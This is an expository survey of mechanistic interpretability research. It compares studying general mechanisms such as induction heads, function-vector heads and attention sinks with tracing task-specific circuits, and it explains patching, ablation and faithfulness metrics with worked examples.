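# General mechanisms versus task circuits as targets for interpretability research

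## The choice, and the tools needed to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well. In the process, the model develops procedures that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers then have to recover them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A large model has too many parts for anyone to study them all, so researchers have to choose where to begin.

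Researchers can study a building block, which is a mechanism that takes part in many unrelated behaviours. An example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Alternatively, they can pick a single behaviour, such as adding two numbers, and look for its task circuit, which is the parts of the model, and the connections between them, that produce that behaviour. The two can overlap, since a task circuit may consist largely of building blocks.

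Researchers disagree about how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) hoped to explain models through a "relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks". They were answering a common criticism of circuit research, that each circuit explains only its own task. They described, but did not endorse, the most pessimistic case, in which "every different task is handled idiomatically by the model". In that case, having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model.

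### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a series of tokens. A token can be a whole word or part of one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model is trained to predict the next token from those before it.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, the running total at each token position that every later part of the model reads and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

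Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one using two separable calculations. The query-key calculation compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, and assigns them weights that sum to one. The output-value calculation determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the result to the stream. For example, at the last word of "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a head might place most of its weight on "Mary" and write a vector that makes "Mary" a more likely next word. Another head could have the same weights but make "Mary" less likely because its output-value calculation is different.

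The MLP block processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as pattern detectors, each with a vector attached. The more closely the residual stream matches a neuron's pattern, the more of its vector the neuron adds to the stream.

Before each block reads the stream, the model normalises it. Layer normalisation, the common version, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some newer models skip the subtraction. Either way, doubling every entry in the stream makes practically no difference to what the next block receives. But a component that writes a very large vector shrinks everything else in proportion, so it can affect the output without favouring any particular word.

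After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. If "Rome" has a logit 3 higher than "Paris", it is about 20 times as probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when that probability is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

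Every component adds to the same stream, so once the normalisation factor is fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP block and the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a head adds directly to the score of "Rome". The head may also change what later components do, which takes an experiment to find out.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing the contribution of one part of a model to see what changes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the logit for "Rome" falls when a researcher sets one head's output to zero. This shows that the head mattered, but not why. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the model's activity on this prompt carries several facts at once: the sentence is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the statement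 is about a location. Losing any of these could lower the logit.

Zero is also an arbitrary value, and the later layers may never have received it in training. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average activity over many inputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that even an average can be abnormal. If a part's normal activity lies on a circle, for example, the average falls in the middle, at a value the activity never takes.

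Activation patching is more targeted, because it replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. The researcher first gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and stores the activity. In the second run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the stored Eiffel Tower activity inserted at one layer and position. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activity carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat this across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

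The pair of prompts used in patching determines what a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two finds the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any part that works identically on both, such as whatever makes the answer a country. A narrow pair of prompts will therefore miss a mechanism that does the same thing on nearly every input, which matters for the choice between building blocks and task circuits.

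The direction of the patch also affects which components a researcher finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Replacing either component's activity in the normal run with activity from a run on random words breaks the completion, so both are necessary. The reverse experiment patches normal activity into the run on random words. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", but patching the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only this second experiment would leave the head out of the circuit.

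Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Some models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled part looked less than a third as important as it was.

### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they usually test it by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains. Say, with invented numbers, that the full model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 4 logits, and that the circuit alone prefers it by 3. The simplest score is 3/4, or 75%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also subtract whatever preference survives when they ablate every component:

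faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If that surviving preference is 1 logit, the same circuit scores (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%.

The choice of ablation is a much bigger problem than the arithmetic. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the best-known task circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The circuit picks the right name to complete sentences like the one about John buying flowers. Its original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they substituted an average or the activity from one other prompt, and whether they did so at every token. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Scores also varied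 widely between prompts under a single method, so the average can be good even when the circuit doesn't explain many of the sentences.

Some of this is more than measurement error, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the mechanisms that make the model produce a name at all, so the circuit has to include them to score well. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves much of what these mechanisms contribute. A task circuit can therefore score well with help from general mechanisms outside it, which makes it look more like a self-contained explanation than it is.

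Mueller and colleagues found another ambiguity in how researchers use faithfulness. Some use it to find the parts that help a model get the right answer, while others use it to find every part that affects the answer, including those that push towards the wrong one. The benchmark has a separate score for each aim.

### Features and attribution graphs

A feature is a finer unit than a component, which is an attention head or a whole MLP block. It is a direction in the model's activity that stands for one recognisable property. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model processing the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" all at once. Features often don't correspond to single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is that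 networks represent more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the MLP blocks that reproduces the blocks' output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed and calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activity by the weight of the connection. The result is an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. The full graph is unreadable, so they prune it, typically removing about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

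In a joint review by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give a small example from Gemma 2, an open model from Google. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active and then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph of these influences also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that such graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. They are partial because the attention weights are fixed, so a graph cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. In addition, the largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top prediction on only about half of their test prompts. They add correction terms so that the outputs agree exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models could still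 reach the same output by different routes. They therefore check the graph by altering features in the original model.

The main limit of attribution graphs for choosing between targets is that each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call them "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. An attribution graph is therefore narrower than a task circuit, and finding a building block with these graphs requires comparing many of them.

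### The leverage argument

The leverage argument is that building blocks are more worth studying because each one helps to explain many behaviours. *Zoom In* contains an early version. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weighted connections join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form "across models and tasks", which they called universality. They had also seen the same abstract patterns recur in different circuits, and called them "motifs", a term from biology. They wrote that understanding one motif gives researchers leverage wherever it occurs, and that motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits, but they wanted a foundation of well-understood circuits first.

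Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image models. This is evidence that the same parts recur across models, but the leverage argument also depends on a single model reusing the same parts across tasks. They expected that if universality proved mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

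An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument's appeal. Suppose a model performs 100 tasks, each with a circuit of 30 attention heads. If the circuits share no heads, researchers have 3,000 heads to explain. If the same 25 heads serve every task, researchers have to explain those 25 plus 5 unique to each task, or 525 in total. In general, with T tasks, n heads per circuit and s heads common to all circuits, the total is s + T(n − s).

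A saving of almost 2,500 explanations is large, but the proportional saving is limited. With 1,000 tasks, the totals become 30,000 and 5,025, a ratio of just under six. Adding more tasks never raises the ratio above six, because each new task still adds five heads of its own to explain.

There is some reason to expect sharing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this kind of research to the hypothesis that networks generalise because they reuse computation. A network that handles inputs it has never seen can hardly have a separate rule for each. But this supports sharing among the examples of one task more directly than sharing between tasks. Merullo and colleagues did find sharing between tasks: the name-completion circuit and a circuit for naming an object's colour had 25 of 32 heads in common. That is close to the invented proportion,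 but they chose the two tasks because they suspected a similarity.

The sum also rests on two assumptions. One is that a shared head does the same job in every task. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things, and Ameisen and colleagues say they work with features because large components have many unrelated roles. If each of the 25 shared heads had four jobs, the total would rise only from 525 to 600, and the argument would still hold. If each did something different in every task, the total would be 3,000, even though a list of heads would still show 25 in common. Shared parts are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism until someone has checked what the parts do.

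The other assumption is that the components the tasks do not share matter little. Of the 525 explanations, 500 concern heads that serve a single task. A researcher who studied only the 25 shared heads would have covered five-sixths of the heads in every circuit, but might still have missed what makes addition different from recalling a capital city. The shared heads could be fetching the inputs while the other five in each circuit perform the computation specific to the task. Counting heads also leaves out the MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues patched only the paths between attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute, so their count does not show whether the two tasks use the same neurons.

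## Induction heads and the claim that they explain in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads, which continue an earlier sequence, in very small transformers without MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt, such as a few worked examples of a task, without any change to its weights. People rely on it to make one model translate, classify or reformat text, so a single mechanism behind most of it would strongly support the leverage argument.

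### How an induction head works

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the position of "sat" therefore carries the information that the previous token was "cat".

The induction head acts at the second "cat". Its query-key calculation compares the current token with the records left by the previous-token head, so most of its attention goes to "sat", where the record matches. Its output-value calculation then copies "sat" and raises that word's logit. If the model outputs "sat", the same two heads raise the logit of "on", and the process repeats through the sentence.

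The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs one head to use another's output, which is why ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head records the position of the current token's last occurrence and the induction head attends to the token after it. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour, and two of them may work differently inside.

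The usual test is a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Randomness matters because no memorised phrase can help. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, score each head by its average attention to the correct earlier position:

score = 1/(s − 1) × the sum of A(s + i, i + 1) for i = 1 to s − 1

A(p, q) is the weight that the head at position p gives to position q. Suppose the sequence is "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven", so s is 4. At the second "lamp", in position 5, an induction head should attend to "river" in position 2, and at positions 6 and 7 it should attend to positions 3 and 4. If the three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

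*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores from 0.87 to 0.98 across eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But the score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, and some heads with high scores do not.

### The sudden change early in training

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this research, and much of the later disagreement comes from the difference. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and researchers count how often the model answers the next one correctly. The other is the general tendency of a model to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues measured the second by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a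 text from the loss at the 500th and averaging over many texts. They picked the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily", and other choices led to the same conclusions.

In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly. It stayed below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion training tokens, then reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. A gap of 0.4 means the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during this abrupt increase. The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in both small and large models. One-layer models developed no induction heads and only a small gap.

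The predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could still appear together because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when models first learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. In one of two interventions to test this, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's information into its query-key calculation. An induction head then needs only one layer, because it no longer depends on a previous-token head. With this change,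 one-layer models developed this improvement, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, though a large model could still use other mechanisms.

The other intervention was ablation, which meant removing the induction heads. In small models without MLP blocks, this eliminated almost all of the gap. In small models with MLP blocks the gap also shrank, but the result was harder to interpret because a head can contribute through the MLP blocks that process its output. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only about 15 snapshots of each from training. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only medium and correlational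 for large ones.

Olsson and colleagues also gave examples from a 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads passed the random-token test but did more than copy. One attended from each word of a German sentence to roughly the word that came next in the English and French versions. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads match and copy meanings by the same method that simpler heads use for tokens. That kind of reuse would make the mechanism worth studying as a building block. However, the examples show only what the heads attend to and promote, and nobody had tested whether the model needed them to translate or classify.

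### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a different set of heads by starting from few-shot tasks. Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites and ends with "tall". Todd and colleagues recorded each head's average output at the end of many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in one head's average output from the intact prompts. If the probability of "short" rises from 0.10 to 0.25, that head scores 0.15 on that prompt. They averaged these scores over many tasks and, in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, kept the top 10 of 448 heads.

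A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. On six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and capital cities, adding it raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given examples.

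Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

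This correlation matters because removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without allowing for this, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

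Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference between the two effects shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about this measure but wrong about few-shot learning.

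The way the heads were selected favours function-vector heads in the comparison. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers, which is very close to the outcome they then measured, although on different tasks. They selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens, which a head can show without much influence on the output. Backup heads may also have compensated for the removed induction heads. Neither point is enough to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but "no more than random" may understate their role.

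In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) report a result that looks more favourable to induction heads. They trained their own models and tested them on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the top induction heads in each layer lowered the combined score by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But they chose the induction heads by induction score alone, so some of the drop may come from heads that also carry function vectors, as in Yin and Steinhardt's first test.

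Sabry and Belz's main experiment tested whether more induction leads to better in-context learning. They inserted short stretches of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text. This made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller model sizes, but it did not reliably improve few-shot performance at any size. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone was clearly better on the 19 tasks. It also depended more on its induction heads. Removing them lowered its score by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained with the added repetitions.

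The result for function-vector heads is stronger evidence against induction heads than against building blocks. Function-vector heads are building blocks too, since Todd and colleagues chose them for their average effect across many tasks. But they don't explain how the model carries out each task. Adding a function vector works in the early and middle layers but has little effect in late ones, which suggests that it triggers a procedure that later layers perform. Someone who fully understood these heads might know how the model recognises that a prompt calls for antonyms without knowing how it gets from "tall" to "short".

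### Differences between architectures

How much a model relies on each type of head also depends on how its layers are built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of layers during training. The third, a looped model, had 28 separate layers and ran eight of them twice on every input.

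Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again sparing heads that also scored highly as the other type. In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the gap between early and late tokens depended more on induction heads. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a long text.

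A likely reason is that growing the model copied a mechanism that was already there. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the 12 came from two of those four, which were already good induction heads before the first duplication.

Ordinary models also vary in how much removing an induction head affects them. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the single strongest induction head from small models and measured how well they continued a repeated sequence. The effect was clear in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect was 2.16 for the MLP block and 1.41 for the head.

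These differences limit how far an explanation of one model applies to another. A researcher who finds induction heads in a new model can be fairly confident about what they do on repeated text, but still needs to measure how much of that model's behaviour depends on them.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' translation example raised the possibility that one head can copy both tokens and meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested this in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the heads that copy tokens are mostly different from the heads that copy meanings.

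Feucht and colleagues' method relies on words that consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for instance, may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Before the model has written "w", a head that copies one token at a time should promote only "w", while a head that copies the whole word should already promote "ax". They patched the output of one head at a time from a prompt that contained the word into one that did not, and measured the effect on the word's second token. They call the heads with the largest effects concept induction heads. To find ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, they measured the effect on the first token of a random string. The two rankings had little overlap. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, where earlier research had found that models store a word's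 meaning.

Ablation in Llama 2 clearly separated the two types. Without its top token induction heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without its concept induction heads, it lost accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but copied nonsense as well as before. With 32 token induction heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would normally repeat exactly. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia.

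Feucht and colleagues also used patching to separate concept induction heads from function-vector heads. When they inserted the output of the concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they instead moved the output of the function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. So concept heads carry a word's meaning, while function-vector heads carry the operation to perform on it, such as translating it into English. The two groups overlap, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score.

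This replaces one mechanism with at least three, but all three take part in many tasks. It weakens the claim about induction heads, though the idea of a short list of building blocks remains fairly plausible.

### Learning tasks without learning to copy

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in training. In the seven Pythia models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. They saw no head change in the other direction. One of their two conjectures is that induction is a simpler mechanism that the model needs before it can develop the more effective one. The other is that these heads perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more purposes.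 Yin and Steinhardt doubted the second conjecture because function-vector heads with low induction scores also mattered.

Watching training cannot show whether the stepping stone is necessary, so Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a loss that rewards copying much less. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training uses ordinary text, but a token does not count towards the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same passage. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" would not count. The second "The" would, because "The" has not followed a full stop before. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

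The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model copied repeated random tokens with 66% lower accuracy than an ordinary model with the same design and training text. The reduced training signal did not cause this drop. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model for which they excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, that model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

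They then gave both models 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance and a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. The HAPAX model still formed function-vector heads and relied on them.

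The lead on the second version may reflect a bias against repeated answers rather than better learning. In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation comes before every answer, so an answer that repeats an earlier one forms a pair that already appeared in the prompt. HAPAX never rewards the model for predicting such a repeat, which discourages it from repeating answers. This hurts the model when the correct answer appears among the examples and helps when it never does. The near tie on the first version and the similar timing are safer evidence that the ability survived.

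This experiment weakens the stepping-stone conjecture but doesn't rule it out. Some induction remained, with one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads scoring above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, so they were not induction heads in the full sense. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repeats such as the same word with and without a space in front, cut copying by 89%. That model still learned many of the tasks. Among tasks where the answer could appear in the examples, it did worse than the ordinary model on most of those where the two clearly differed. The HAPAX and ordinary models were both weak by current standards, with accuracy around 20%, and the main results come from a single training run of each. A run at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

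HAPAX also helps to explain the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw, which was mostly the start of copying rather than of in-context learning in general. In the ordinary model, the gap between tokens 50 and 500 grew abruptly, as before. In the HAPAX model, the gap got worse over training, even as the model learned the tasks. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only at positions where copying could not supply the right token, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden change.

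Copying is still a large part of predicting text. For nearly a third of the training tokens, an induction head could in principle have predicted the right token by copying it from earlier in the passage. That figure is an upper limit on what the heads contribute, because it includes common pairs such as "of the", whose second word a model can predict from the first alone.

### Explaining a surprising result with known parts

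Induction heads have also explained a behaviour that other researchers had attributed to a more sophisticated mechanism. Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by starting at one word and repeatedly stepping to a random neighbour, then gave a language model the list but not the grid. After about 1,000 words, Llama 3.1 8B assigned around 90% of its probability to valid next words. When the researchers reduced the model's activity for each word to two dimensions, the 16 words formed a recognisable picture of the grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations into a map, which allows it to predict well.

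Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed that the model does not need a map of the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the two words are neighbours on the grid, so "bird" is always a valid step from "apple". An induction head that predicts a word that followed "apple" earlier therefore always predicts a valid step. In a list of 1,400 words, each word occurs nearly 90 times on average, which is plenty for all its neighbours to have followed it at least once.

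Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in the model with the standard test on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. Removing four induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and removing 32 reduced it to about 0.40. Removing 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30. Accuracy was about 0.85 after removing 32 randomly chosen heads.

The map responded differently. It survived the removal of 32 induction heads, so an intact map was not enough for good predictions. It broke up when Arditi removed 32 previous-token heads, which suggested where it came from. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current one, and in this list the preceding word is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, the average activity for "apple" therefore becomes a mixture of "apple" and the words around it. To check whether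 this would be enough to produce a map, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector e and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

new e(i) = e(i) + the average of e(j) over the neighbours j of word i

The random vectors showed no pattern when reduced to two dimensions. After this single step, they formed a clear grid.

This is close to what the leverage argument predicts. Arditi accounted for most of a result that had looked like a new ability with two mechanisms that researchers had described years earlier and an existing test for finding them, without having to search for a grid-tracing circuit. The mechanisms also implied that the map could stay intact while accuracy collapsed, which did not follow from Park and colleagues' account.

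However, the explanation is incomplete. Removing 32 induction heads left accuracy at 0.40, compared with about 0.2 for guessing evenly among the 16 words, and accuracy still rose as the list grew longer. The remaining ability might come from weaker induction heads or a different mechanism. Arditi also points out that real previous-token heads transform what they copy, and that the model has many layers, whereas the simple calculation has one step. The calculation also does not explain why the map becomes visible only late in the list, even though previous-token heads are active from the first words.

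Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid, where recalling the last successor is always a correct strategy. In many other sequences, the right continuation depends on structure that the current token does not reveal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested synthetic sequences of that kind and found that removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Induction heads are necessary for these sequences too, but they depend on other heads to determine which earlier example to copy from.

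## Attention sinks and massive activations

An induction head has nothing to copy when the current token has not appeared earlier in the text. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so it has to attend to something. In most large language models, heads with nothing to contribute attend mainly to the first token. A token like this, which attracts attention regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker that opens the text. Few mechanisms are more general, so sinks are a good test of the leverage argument.

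### How a head switches itself off

In the query-key calculation, a head scores each visible token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / the sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

An attention head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The weights depend only on differences between the tokens' scores, so a head cannot produce a small output by giving every token a low score.

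In this example with invented numbers, each value vector is a single number. The first token has value 0 and the next three have value 2. If the attention scores are 6, 1, 0 and 1, the first token gets a weight of 0.98 and the head outputs 0.03, so the head is practically off. If the last token matches what the head responds to and scores 10 instead, its weight becomes 0.98 and the output rises to 1.96. Without the first token, the original scores of 1, 0 and 1 would give weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the head would output a full-sized update of 2 even though no token matched.

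Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the opening marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text without running out of memory, and the obvious method was to store keys and values for only the most recent tokens. When they stored only the last 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they stored the first four tokens and the last 1,020, the perplexity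 was 5.40.

The meaning of the first four tokens did not matter, because replacing them with line breaks still gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token becomes a sink because every later token can attend to it, so training can make it a sink for all of them. The damage from dropping the first tokens varies by model. For Falcon-7B, perplexity was 17.9 without them and 12.1 with them.

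The sink sometimes appears after the start of the text. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the sink in Mistral-7B is the first delimiter, such as a full stop, unless the text begins with the special opening marker.

### From a few huge numbers to a sink

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These are single entries of the residual stream that exceed 100 and are around 1,000 times the median entry or more. On a short sentence, Llama 2 7B had at most four among about 40,000 entries. The largest was above 2,000, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two channels (dimensions of the residual stream), and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In later layers, attention concentrated on those tokens.

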